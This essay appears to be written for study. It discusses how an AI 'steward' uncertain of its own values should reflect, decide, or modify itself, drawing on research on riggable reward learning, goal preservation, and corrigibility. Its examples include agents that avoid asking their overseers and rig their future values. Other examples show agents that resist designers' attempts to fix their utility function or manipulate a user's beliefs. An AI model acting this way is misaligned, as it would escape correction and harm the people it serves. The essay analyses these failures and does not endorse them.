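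Adding more checks doesn't remove the difficulty. If ten copies of the steward deliberate for a thousand years, a hundred copies deliberating for a billion years might find mistakes the first ten missed, and Carlsmith sees no natural place to stop. A commenter on his essay recommends changing the agent in small steps, with the agent approving each step before taking it. This would rule out sudden rewiring. But as the commenter grants, even early steps could change the balance between the agent's conflicting desires, and the method helps less once it has fixed the obvious problems.

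### Sixty copies against forty

Suppose that the steward runs 100 copies of itself, which read the same library in different orders. After a thousand years, 60 of them value only welfare and 40 value tradition as well. The steward can't conclude from this split alone that there is a 60% chance that its idealized values are welfare alone.

That would make sense if one copy had authority and the steward didn't know which. The steward would also have more to learn if some copies had reasoned badly. But suppose it has read every transcript, found no mistakes, and found nothing about itself that favors one reading order over another. Its situation is then like knowing that a bag contains 60 red marbles and 40 white ones when nobody has drawn a marble. Someone who had drawn one without looking could be 60% confident that it was red, but until then there is no drawn marble to be confident about.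 Similarly, the steward knows what each copy concluded, but nothing has singled out one copy's conclusion as the one that counts.

More runs wouldn't help. From 100 copies, the steward could infer that roughly 50% to 70% of all such copies would come to value only welfare. If it ran 10,000 and the split stayed the same, the range would shrink to between 59% and 61%, but the proportion would be no closer to 100%.

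The proportion also depends on how the steward set up the experiment. Suppose that 80% of copies that begin with moral theory come to value only welfare, compared with 40% of copies that begin by living in the settlements. If half of the 100 copies start each way, 60 come to value only welfare. If 90 start with moral theory, 76 do. The steward can't treat 60% as a measurement of its values unless something makes one mix of starting points the right one.

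The steward's values are therefore under-defined on this point. The steward could still doubt this, because it might have overlooked a reason to favor one reading order, or because idealizing subjectivism might be false. Running more copies of the same kind wouldn't remove either doubt.

It still has to decide about the schools. The two groups of copies could rate the options as the two candidates did in the earlier hedging example:

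| Option | Rating by the 60 copies | Rating by the 40 copies | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the schools | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Teach both languages | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Leave the schools alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the steward weights each group by its size, it should teach both languages. This weighting again requires a common scale for the two sets of ratings. *Aggregating moral preferences* (Adler, 2016) raises a similar problem for theories on which the idealized preferences of a community of advisors determine what is moral. If the advisors rank the options differently, such a theory has to explain how their rankings combine into moral facts.

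Voting needs no common scale, but a majority vote would close the schools. Proportional chances voting is less one-sided, because an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. *Parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* recommends an approach based on this method, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The steward would have to assign delegates by the number of copies instead, since it has no confidence to divide.

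Delegates who can trade might do better than the lottery. By their own ratings, the 60 expect 9.2 from the lottery and would get 8 if the steward taught both languages, a loss of 1.2. The 40 expect −10.8 and would get 3, a gain of 13.8, so they could offer the 60 their votes on some other question in return for agreeing. But the copies might not agree on the rules of the parliament, because the 60 do best under majority rule and the 40 do better under weighting.

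Another response is to tolerate the indeterminacy and act only on what the copies agree about. All 100 would rather have the schools teach both languages than leave the schools alone, so the steward can rule out the second option without deciding whether tradition matters. Carlsmith argues that torturing cats would be a mistake for him because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to do it, even if they disagreed about much else. In the same way, some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary.

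Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a proposal that applies this idea to humanity. A superintelligent AI would do what most people would want it to do if they knew and understood far more, but only to the extent that they would predictably want the same things. Nearly everyone might agree about not being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. Acting only on agreement would not settle whether the steward should close the schools or teach both languages, because its copies disagree about that.

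Gloor doesn't think under-defined values are always a problem. An agent might understand its options and be content to leave some questions open. But it might also have avoided forming convictions because it wrongly believed that reflection would eventually reveal the moral truth, and it might approach reflection differently once it realized its mistake.

Finally, the steward could treat the transcripts as advice and decide that tradition will matter to it, even though most of its copies concluded otherwise. On Carlsmith's view, it would be creating part of its own ideal rather than discovering that it had valued tradition all along.

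### The hope of convergence

A thousand years might also be too short to conclude that the steward's values are under-defined. If 80 of the copies valued only welfare after two thousand years and 95 did after four thousand, the original split would look like a stage on the way to agreement. There is reason to expect something like this, because the copies all started from the same steward and could read one another's transcripts. A copy that had begun with moral theory could then live in the settlements, and each copy could see how its reading order had shaped its views and try to correct for this.

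But they might do all this and still disagree. People usually keep loving their hometown even when they know they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. Carlsmith thinks convergence is possible and would be convenient, but he also imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every copy on its way to full information. The copies would then agree completely, but the steward might still wonder whether they had gone wrong. Convergence supports a result better when it comes from procedures that are likely to fail in different ways.

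Subjectivism doesn't require different agents to converge. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) defends a version on which a fact is a reason for an agent to do something if and only if the agent, when rational, would be disposed to do it because of that fact. Since he doesn't assume that rationality would lead everyone to the same judgments, two stewards with different concerns could have different reasons without either being mistaken. The 60/40 split is harder to accommodate because all the copies came from one steward. Jurjako deliberately leaves the idea of rationality somewhat open, so his account may not determine which copies' dispositions count.

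Gloor argues that the case for betting on convergence works only for an agent whose values are still under-defined. The case is that if the steward's reflections would eventually converge, it could miss the answer by acting too early, and if they wouldn't, no outcome would be better than another, so it would lose nothing by betting. But an agent with firm convictions could lose something it cares about by deferring to a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary.

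The bet can lose value even for the undecided steward, because delay affects the settlements in ways that all its copies care about. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the copies will eventually agree. If they do, it thinks there is a 60% chance that they will agree on welfare alone and a 40% chance that they will include tradition. It would then close the schools in the first case and teach both languages in the second, which is worth 7.2 on average. Teaching both languages without waiting is worth 6, so agreement would gain it 1.2, and a 20% chance of agreement makes waiting worth 0.24. The steward should wait if the delay would lose less than that, and otherwise act. It could also start teaching both languages now while its copies continued, because it could still close the schools later.

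If the steward became certain that the split was permanent, further reflection would reveal nothing more. Waiting would then have no benefit, and even a small loss from delay would be a reason to act.

Hedging could still be reasonable, but for a different reason. While the steward was uncertain, teaching both languages protected it against being wrong about its idealized values. Once it knows there is no answer, it can't be wrong in that way. It might still teach both languages because it thinks both outlooks have some claim on it, much as a judge might divide an estate between two heirs with equally good claims. But this is a view about how to treat unresolved values, and a steward that didn't share it could close the schools without ignoring any fact about what it values.

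The steward's reasons for deferring would change too. The elders' objections could still teach it about life in the settlements, but they could no longer be evidence of which outlook was really its own. The steward could still let the inhabitants choose between closing the schools and teaching both languages, since its idealized values would neither require this nor count against it.

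## What if the agent can change itself to make one answer true?

The steward could make its copies agree instead of waiting to see whether they do. If it deleted its fondness for old festivals and then ran a hundred new copies, nearly all of them might come to value only welfare. It could also push them toward that answer without editing anything, by having every copy begin with moral theory. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on how it scores its own future. Under some natural ways of scoring, an agent has a strong reason to acquire whichever values are easiest to satisfy.

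### The child who can choose an answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a reward function while still learning it. A reward function gives a number to each complete course of events. In the paper's main example, a child unsure whether to go into banking or medicine asks one parent which career to value, and the parent's answer settles the question for the child. Success comes more easily in banking, so a child who ends up valuing banking scores 10, and one who ends up valuing medicine scores 1.

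If the child is sure that its parents agree but doesn't know what they think, asking either of them reveals something that was already true. This learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the world determines the right reward function and the child's actions affect only how much it finds out.

The parents might instead make up their minds independently, each with a 50% chance of saying "banker". The child then has a 50% chance of ending up as a banker whichever parent it asks. This process is unriggable, meaning that no action changes the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with. But the child can still influence which career it ends up valuing. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will value banking if it asks her and medicine if it asks him, so neither career was the right answer before it asked.

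Finally, the child may know that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", so choosing whom to ask means choosing the goal. The learning process is riggable because the agent's own actions can shift the expected result. A child who wants to score well on whatever reward function it ends up with will ask its mother.

The agent will even give up reward to do so. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point by either reward function, asking her is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child still asks her. But a child who asked the father and then became a banker anyway would score 10 by the banker's reward function. Asking the mother is the worse action by both reward functions the child is deciding between. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing its score under an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain by every candidate reward function.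 Any riggable process can lead to such a loss with suitable reward functions.

Unriggable processes also have problems. In another example, a coin toss determines which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent wants that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can change itself so that it will want the opposing side to win instead. It is still 50% likely to favor white and 50% likely to favor black, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the change anyway, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

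Armstrong and colleagues show that every unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one over a large enough set of possible worlds. To get an equivalent process for the child with independent parents, they have to suppose that when both parents favor banking, the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. The child would behave the same way, but nobody would have described its question like that, so the equivalence is less reassuring than it sounds.

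### What the agents did in the gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a version of this problem. An agent starts on a small grid with money one square north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, and the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives each function half the weight.

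They compared this standard agent with one whose goal was set by the answer the mother would give if the agent went straight to her. They also used that answer to calculate the standard agent's true score.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
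| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip. It can predict the mother's answer, but its learning rule gives banking full weight only after she answers. The other agent relies on the prediction and goes straight to the money.

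The second row is more worrying. The standard agent can predict that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, which would leave it with at most 1 point. As long as it doesn't ask, the money seems to be worth half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. So it never asks, and it collects money that is worthless under the only reward function either parent would have given it.

The result in the third row depends more on how the researchers set up the comparison. The standard agent loses points because it asks the father and follows his answer when the parents disagree, but this is an error only because Armstrong and colleagues made the mother's answer the correct one. In the second row, refusing to ask is a mistake whichever parent's answer counts as correct, since both would have said the same thing.

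### Choosing a path of reflection

The steward chooses a path of reflection much as the child chooses a parent. In the earlier example, 80% of the copies that began with moral theory came to value only welfare, compared with 40% of those that began by living in the settlements. A steward that came to value only welfare would close the schools, which would be worth 10 to it. One that came to value tradition too would have the schools teach both languages, which would be worth 3 to it.

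If the steward scores each path by the values it would have at the end, starting with theory averages 8.6 and starting in the settlements averages 5.8. By this scoring, it should start with theory. But theory scores higher only because welfare alone is easier to satisfy, which isn't evidence that theory is the better guide to the steward's values. The steward would choose theory even if doing so made the outcome 2 points worse by either set of values, since 6.6 is still more than 5.8.

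A less capable steward might not be able to exploit the choice. Suppose it must reflect using one of two libraries, and it knows only that each has an independent 60% chance of leading it to value welfare alone. It then has a 60% chance of ending up with those values whichever library it picks. If it becomes able to forecast both results before choosing, it can pick a library that leads to those values whenever at least one does, which raises the chance to 84%. Better self-prediction can therefore make a learning process riggable that wasn't riggable before.

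The steward could also make the other mistakes from the gridworld. Suppose it could prove that reflection would lead it to value only welfare. If it counted those values as its own only after going through the reflection, it might spend a thousand years confirming what it already knew. Or it might foresee that another year in the settlements would make it love tradition, and stay away to keep giving tradition only part of the weight, which might look like open-mindedness to an observer.

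### Why would an agent keep the values it has?

According to a well-known argument, a capable agent would not change its values for convenience. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. Its later self would work against everything the original agent wanted. An agent that can foresee this will judge the change by its current goal and refuse it.

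Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different function. A function might take up so much memory that deleting an unused part was worthwhile. An agent might also have a strategic reason to change its function. The steward, for example, might gain from making itself want revenge on raiders, even if taking revenge would leave it much worse off, because raiders who knew this would stay away.

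Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the argument as a set of theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They compare three kinds of agent, all of which can rewrite themselves in any way.

The first kind of agent, called hedonistic, scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives the maximum score to everything. In the paper's example, a chess-playing program discovers a bug that lets it type a command into the game's text interface and replace its utility function with the constant 1. It then gets maximum utility whether it wins or loses. At worst, its only remaining goal would be to survive so that it keeps getting that score.

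An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present function but doesn't predict that changing itself will change its later behavior. It is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. The third kind, a realistic agent, also uses its present function but predicts how its modified self would behave. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, any policy it later switches to will do equally well by the original function in the situations the agent actually reaches. A realistic chess program would predict that it would play badly if its score were constant, so it would leave its function alone.

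They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its effects and judges the future by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the original function. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. And if the function is supposed to change as the agent learns about values, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. This second problem is serious for the steward, because it is still finding out what it values.

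In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and is choosing something that will prevent her from achieving it. Elsewhere in the discussion, a co-author defends a similar choice by Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up the goal and turns down some cake the next day. The co-author says that Ronya fails by the standard of that goal, but that it is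 no longer her goal.

The two sides seem to mean different things by having a goal. Marian has a reason to press the button if she wants the wall to be blue on the second day regardless of what she wants by then, but not if she only wants to satisfy the goals she has at each moment. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents covers the first kind of goal, but it doesn't show that every capable agent must have goals of that kind. Whether an agent preserves its goals therefore depends on how it scores the future as well as on how intelligent it is.

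### Small errors in choosing a successor

Real agents make mistakes, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that these mistakes can undo the result. In its model, an agent's choices may fall short of the best available by a small amount ε, measured from the start. The agent also discounts the future, so each step counts for only a fraction γ of the one before. In the worst case, the value it stands to lose from step t onwards is ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1−γ).

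For example, if γ is 0.99 and the agent can earn up to 1 point per step, the future is worth at most 100. About 917 steps ahead, discounting has shrunk rewards by a factor of 10,000, so losing the entire future from that point on lowers the value at the start by only 0.01. An agent that tolerates an error of 0.01 could therefore choose a successor that behaves well for 917 steps and terribly after that.

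Errors in the agent's values don't grow this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 points out of 100, however many times it modifies itself. It keeps the slightly wrong function for the same reason it would have kept the right one.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly, and they assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Even so, the steward might sincerely try to preserve its values over a long series of upgrades and still lose them through its own mistakes.

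Experiments on language models do not yet test the argument very directly. When Stroganov let models rewrite their own prompts, their main stated values stayed stable, and the final prompts depended more on the model than on its objective. That looks like goal preservation, but the models had nothing to gain from adopting values that were easier to satisfy.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to describe itself differently changes its stated preferences about being modified or replaced. Some of the retrained models were more likely than the original models to reject changes to whatever they took themselves to be. These were single, hypothetical choices, but they suggest that an AI's attitude to changing itself could come from a trained self-description, without any calculation about future goals. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement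 in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the theorems above as conditional results about idealized agents. It leaves open how far those conditions hold when language models revise themselves many times.

### Three designs on one example

The steward is uncertain about its values, so "judge the future by your current values" could mean more than one thing. Suppose it is choosing between values A and B. It thinks that if it left its reflection alone, it would have a 30% chance of endorsing A and a 70% chance of endorsing B. It has the resources to pursue only one. Pursuing A would yield 10 by A's standard and nothing by B's, and pursuing B would yield 1 by B's standard and nothing by A's.

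| How the steward scores its future | What it does | Score by its own reckoning | Expected score by its original reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever values it ends up with | Makes itself value A, then pursues A | 10 | 3 |
| By its present mixture, permanently | Pursues A and stops reflecting | 3 | 3 |
| By what its original reflection would say | Reflects first if this costs less than 0.7 | 3.7 minus the cost | 3.7 minus the cost |

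A steward of the first kind would adopt A whatever the probabilities, because satisfying A scores 10 and satisfying B scores only 1. Honest reflection would score 3.7 on average, so the steward would give up as much as 6.3 to rig the result. It would adopt A even if it were 99% sure that its reflection would favor B. If it could instead make itself value the world exactly as it already is, and that scored 100, it would do so and have nothing left to accomplish.

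In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find a similar incentive in AI systems that serve people. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rated each later exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps, while one that counts only his final opinion will convert him even if it has just one.

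The steward that freezes its mixture doesn't rig its values, but it doesn't learn either. By the mixture, pursuing A is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and pursuing B is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If the steward reflected, there would be a 30% chance that its later self pursued A and a 70% chance that it pursued B, so reflecting is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.39. That is less than the 3 it expects from pursuing A now, so it would refuse to reflect even if reflection used no resources, and would give up as much as 1.61 in expected value to avoid it. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem that learning which uses no resources never lowers expected utility, as judged in advance. The theorem assumes that learning leaves the utility function unchanged, and this steward regards reflection as a change to its utility function.

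*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the mistake with an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths. It gives each possibility a 50% chance and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It could ask its programmer which is right. If it judges the results by its present mixture, asking is worth 1 and causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

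Letting the programmer's answer settle the agent's values doesn't solve the problem if the agent can choose whether to ask. If Armstrong's agent can predict that the programmer would say "cake", then asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1. Not asking would leave its values split and let it count the three deaths as 1.5, so it prefers not to ask, like the gridworld agent that avoided both parents.

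A steward that answers to its original reflection treats the result as information. If it reflects first, it will pursue A in the 30% of cases where A is right and B in the rest, for an expected value of 3.7 before costs. If it acts now, its best option is to pursue A, for an expected value of 3. It should therefore reflect if reflection costs less than 0.7. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) formally models the same kind of choice, between acting on one's current utility function and refining it first.

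Only this third steward shows restraint because it is unsure of its idealized values, and it does so only while reflecting loses little enough value. If reflecting meant a loss of 1, all three stewards would pursue A at once. They would behave differently if someone later gave them a trustworthy transcript showing that the original reflection favored B. The third steward would switch to B if it still could. The first would keep pursuing A because it now sincerely valued A, and the second would ignore the transcript because its mixture was fixed.

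In this example, the third steward would gain nothing by changing itself. It could make itself love A, but that would not make its original reflection any more likely to have favored A. The change would only stop the steward from turning to B if B was right.

### Anchoring to an untouched reflection

Armstrong and colleagues describe a general method for building an agent of this third kind. If its designers tell the agent to maximize whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence the answer. If they tell it to maximize whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. The method is to tell it to maximize what someone would have written in the next hour if the designers had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

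The method works for any learning process. One chooses a default way of behaving and defines the right values as those the process would have produced under that default. In the gridworld, the default was to go straight to the mother. For the steward, it could be to reflect without editing itself and without choosing books for the conclusions they lead to.

The steward could make this practical by saving a copy of itself before it gained the power to change its own values, then running the copy to find out what it would have concluded on reflection without tampering. A steward that took that conclusion as its standard would have a good reason to guard the copy against tampering, including its own, while one that scored itself by whatever values it ended up with would not.

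But someone has to specify the reference reflection in advance, including its starting state, library, reading order, length and rules for handling disagreement. The steward has an 80% chance of valuing only welfare if the reflection begins with moral theory, and a 40% chance if it begins in the settlements. A steward that chose the order after learning these figures would still be rigging the result, only one step earlier. Choosing the order at random would prevent this, but it wouldn't explain why the order drawn should have any authority.

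The specification also has to define what counts as leaving the reflection alone. Twenty years of governing the settlements would change the steward in ways it might reasonably regard as learning. If only the copy from before those years counts, the steward can't benefit from them. The copy could read the steward's records, but the steward decides where to go and what to write down, so it could steer the copy's conclusions without recording anything false.

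Carroll and colleagues face a similar choice when they compare eight objectives for an AI system whose user's values can change. One objective evaluates the system by the values the person would have developed without it. This avoids locking in the person's initial opinions, but it gives the system no incentive to help them improve more than they would have alone.

Anchoring a system to someone's original values doesn't rule out changing the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate being one. A system faithful to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, a steward anchored to its original reflection might change its own feelings if this helped it do what that reflection favored. The anchor protects the standard by which the steward judges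 its actions, but its later attitudes can still change. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives they examine either reward some influence people wouldn't want or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

A mistake in the reference would also be hard to fix. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, which means much has to be "sorted out rigorously in advance". Even the instruction to ask a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". If the steward's designers left the settlements' own literature out of the reference library, the steward could agree that a better library would have led to a different answer and still have no reason to accept that answer, because its values are defined as the result of using the library they specified.

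### Rules that need no reference reflection

One could instead require that no action change what the agent expects to conclude. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", by analogy with a rule about evidence. A rational agent can't expect an observation to raise its confidence in a claim on average, because if it did, it should already be more confident. Similarly, a steward that gives tradition a 40% chance could expect reflection to move that chance to 0% or 100%, but the average it expects would have to stay at 40%.

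The rule needs strengthening because messages can link values to facts. Suppose Armstrong's agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to make. It expects to score 1.5, since it will make three of whichever is easier and each value has a 50% chance of being right. If a reliable source told it that the right value was the harder one, it would expect to score only 1. The message would satisfy the rule, because cakes and deaths would still be equally likely to be right, but the agent would have a reason to avoid hearing it.

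Under Armstrong's stronger rule, no action may change the agent's expected credence in any value, even given some further fact. An agent that followed this rule and judged its future acts by its future values would gain nothing by manipulating what it learned. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the rule may be too strict to be useful.

He offers a simpler design that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent switches from one utility function to another, it receives a utility adjustment that exactly cancels what it expected to gain or lose from the switch. It therefore gains nothing by causing or blocking the change, and it fully pursues the first function before the switch and the second afterwards. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly aims to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to preserve them when updates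 arrive through designated channels.

Indifference would stop the steward from rigging its values, but it wouldn't make the steward reflect. In the example with A and B, an indifferent steward would pursue A for an expected 3 until someone told it to change. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain according to its present values, and it might not maintain the part of itself that receives updates. It would accept correction from people, but reflective value uncertainty would not make it cautious.

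An anchored steward does have a reason to reflect, as long as its original reflection has a definite result. If 60 untouched copies would value only welfare and 40 would value tradition as well, there is no single result for the anchor to preserve. A steward that then edited itself until every new copy agreed would not be hiding the answer from itself. Whether it would be making a mistake depends on whether its values were there to be discovered or are partly its own to decide.

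## Are values discovered or decided, and does it matter for restraint?

If values are discovered, where the steward's reflection leads is already settled, and running its untouched copies would only reveal the answer. If values are decided, reflection supplies facts and arguments, but the steward has to commit itself at some point, and there is no answer to find until it does. Carlsmith compares the hope behind the first view to thinking that a seed has already determined the tree. He doubts that people are always like this, because they may not yet be "made" enough for their values to follow from what they are.

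Gloor thinks the truth lies somewhere between discovering values and deciding them, but the difference still matters, especially to a steward that could settle its values now. It could settle on the wrong answer if its values are there to be discovered, but if it has to decide them, there may be no wrong answer, and any reason to wait would have to be something other than the risk of error.

### An agent that only asks what it would choose

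Suppose the steward ought to do whatever it would choose to do with full information, and it now has full information. To decide whether it ought to close the schools, it tries to work out whether it would choose to. But it wants to choose what it ought to choose, so it is back at the first question. Carlsmith uses a circle like this to show what is wrong with a purely passive attitude to one's own values, which treats every choice as an attempt to match an existing standard. The steward could escape the circle by simply choosing. This would be an active choice, which creates the standard, so whatever the steward chose would be right. Carlsmith takes the contrast between passive and active from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

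Some versions of idealizing subjectivism avoid the circle. If an agent's idealized values depend on what it would desire, a fully informed steward could notice what it desires without choosing anything. It would need to choose only if its desires conflicted and nothing about it settled which should prevail.

Carlsmith goes further and holds that an agent can reject its idealized self even if every procedure leads to the same one. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend doesn't have to accept that self's values, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

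This is hard to reconcile with the definition of idealizing subjectivism. If something is valuable for the friend because his idealized self would value it, it remains valuable even if he refuses to listen to that self. Carlsmith responds by weakening the view to little more than the claims that people can be wrong about the means to what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. He argues for this mainly on the grounds that no one has found a procedure with authority of its own. If someone found one, the reply to the friend would be much less convincing.

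On the weaker view, the steward's copies are advisers. Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself that has unlimited time and uses it to copy itself, invent new minds and build a civilization. He would readily defer to the ghosts at first, but his confidence would fade as they became harder to understand. Eventually, judging whether they had gone wrong would be more like deciding than discovering. The steward might likewise trust what its copies wrote in their first century of reflection more than what they wrote in their last.

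### Predicting oneself and deciding what to do

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, describes a man who has just received a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away. His friends tell him that saving it would be better. He agrees, but says he was only predicting what he would do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His prediction may be excellent, but he is mistaken to treat his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide.

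The philosopher Berislav Marušić calls this "epistemic evasion" and thinks people commit it whenever they use evidence to predict something that is up to them. White finds this view too strict. Someone who is usually cruel to her mother on the phone might email her on Mother's Day instead of calling. She can expect to break a resolution to be kind and still accept that she would be responsible for breaking it.

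But there are limits to how people may use such predictions. In another of White's cases, Pierre knows that he is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to reveal a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. The email serves the same aim that made a kind phone call the best option, which is to spare the mother's feelings. Pierre's popularity was never a good enough reason to betray his friend, and predicting that he will do so anyway doesn't make it one. White concludes that people may act on such a prediction to limit the damage, but not to pursue an aim that they would have had to give up to behave well.

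Suppose the steward believes it should preserve the dialects but predicts that a century in power will make it indifferent to them. It could reasonably give the inhabitants control of the archive now, but it could not justify closing the schools today by arguing that it would close them eventually and that the buildings would sell for a good price this year.

White's rule doesn't apply if the steward expects to give up the dialects because it will find a good argument for doing so, since that would not be a failure. Whether this forecast should influence the steward depends on whether its values are discovered or decided. If they are discovered, the forecast is evidence about them, much like an expert's opinion. If they are decided, the forecast only concerns a choice the steward has yet to make, and White agrees with Spohn and Levi that the probability of making a choice is no reason for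 or against making it.

### Commitment as a source of reasons

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) explains how a decision could create a reason that did not exist before. Her main example is a man called Harry who needs a kidney. Someone who is only dating him casually may have no special reason to give him one, but someone committed to him may. Chang means by a commitment something a person can do alone, like resolving that Harry is "the one", unlike a promise, which another person has to be aware of. In her view, the core of a commitment is an act of willing Harry's needs to be reasons for oneself. Under the right conditions this act makes them reasons, much as stipulating the meaning of a made-up word gives it that meaning.

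Chang calls reasons that don't come from the will "given" reasons. A person can create new ones only where the given reasons run out, either because they don't settle which option is better or because they favor one option, but not by a definite amount. When they favor one option, a commitment can strengthen or weaken the overall case for it but can't reverse it. For example, a cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine might have most reason to keep her kidney. Committing herself to Harry would give her some reason to donate it, but not enough to make donating the right choice.

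The steward's copies can illustrate both cases. Closing the schools is 2 points better than teaching both languages by the standards of the copies that value only welfare, but 23 points worse by the standards of those that also value tradition. If the second outlook gets weight *w* and the first gets 1 − *w*, the advantage of closing the schools is 2 − 25*w*.

| Weights that the given reasons allow | Advantage of closing the schools | What a commitment could do |
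|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Anywhere from +2 to −23 | Decide between the options |
| Anything from 0.2 to 1 | Anywhere from −3 to −23 | Strengthen or weaken the case for teaching both languages, but not reverse it |

In the first row, the steward could commit to tradition and so give itself most reason to teach both languages, or it could commit to welfare alone and close the schools. Neither choice would go against its given reasons.

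Chang uses the limit on commitments to answer an old objection to the idea that the will creates reasons. The philosopher Jerry Cohen objected that a Mafioso could then make it right to shoot a rival in the kneecaps just by willing it. Chang replies that the Mafioso has stronger given reasons not to shoot, and no act of will can reverse them.

This reply may be less useful to a subjectivist. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, counts reasons based on desires as given because people can't desire things at will. Nobody could start wanting to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake just because someone offered a million dollars for wanting it. They could try hypnosis, but Chang doesn't count causing a desire in this way as willing it. Self-editing would work like hypnosis that never failed. If all the steward's given reasons came from its desires, it could edit those desires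 so that its given reasons favored whatever it liked. Chang's limit would therefore restrain such an agent only if some given reasons didn't depend on its desires, and Chang believes that some don't. Otherwise, the steward would need a reason not to edit itself in the first place.

It is also hard to explain how willing could create a reason. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang considers explanations that appeal to social practices, normative principles, human interests or values, and finds them inadequate. Someone who denies that willing can create reasons can still say that the steward may choose either option when its reasons run out, but not that choosing gives it a new reason.

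### The charge of arbitrariness

Chang thinks making a commitment differs from tossing a coin, even when no reason favors one commitment over another. If people merely had sufficient reason to live in any of several ways, a machine could pick a way of life for each of them at random, and their lives would be no less rational. She finds this deeply unsatisfying. By committing, people put themselves behind something and so help make themselves who they are. They can also have given reasons to commit, since it may be good to control one's own life instead of leaving it to chance.

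But such reasons support making some commitment, not any particular one. Chang accepts this. In her view, nothing guides the choice of which reason to create, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to call the choice a mistake. Carlsmith, who likens his own view to existentialism, observes that people aren't indifferent when they make such choices, whereas they would be if choosing between two identical bales of hay. He is hopeful about finding a fuller answer but doesn't claim to have one. Strong feeling doesn't seem to be enough, because a steward committed to the opposite outlook would care just as much about that one.

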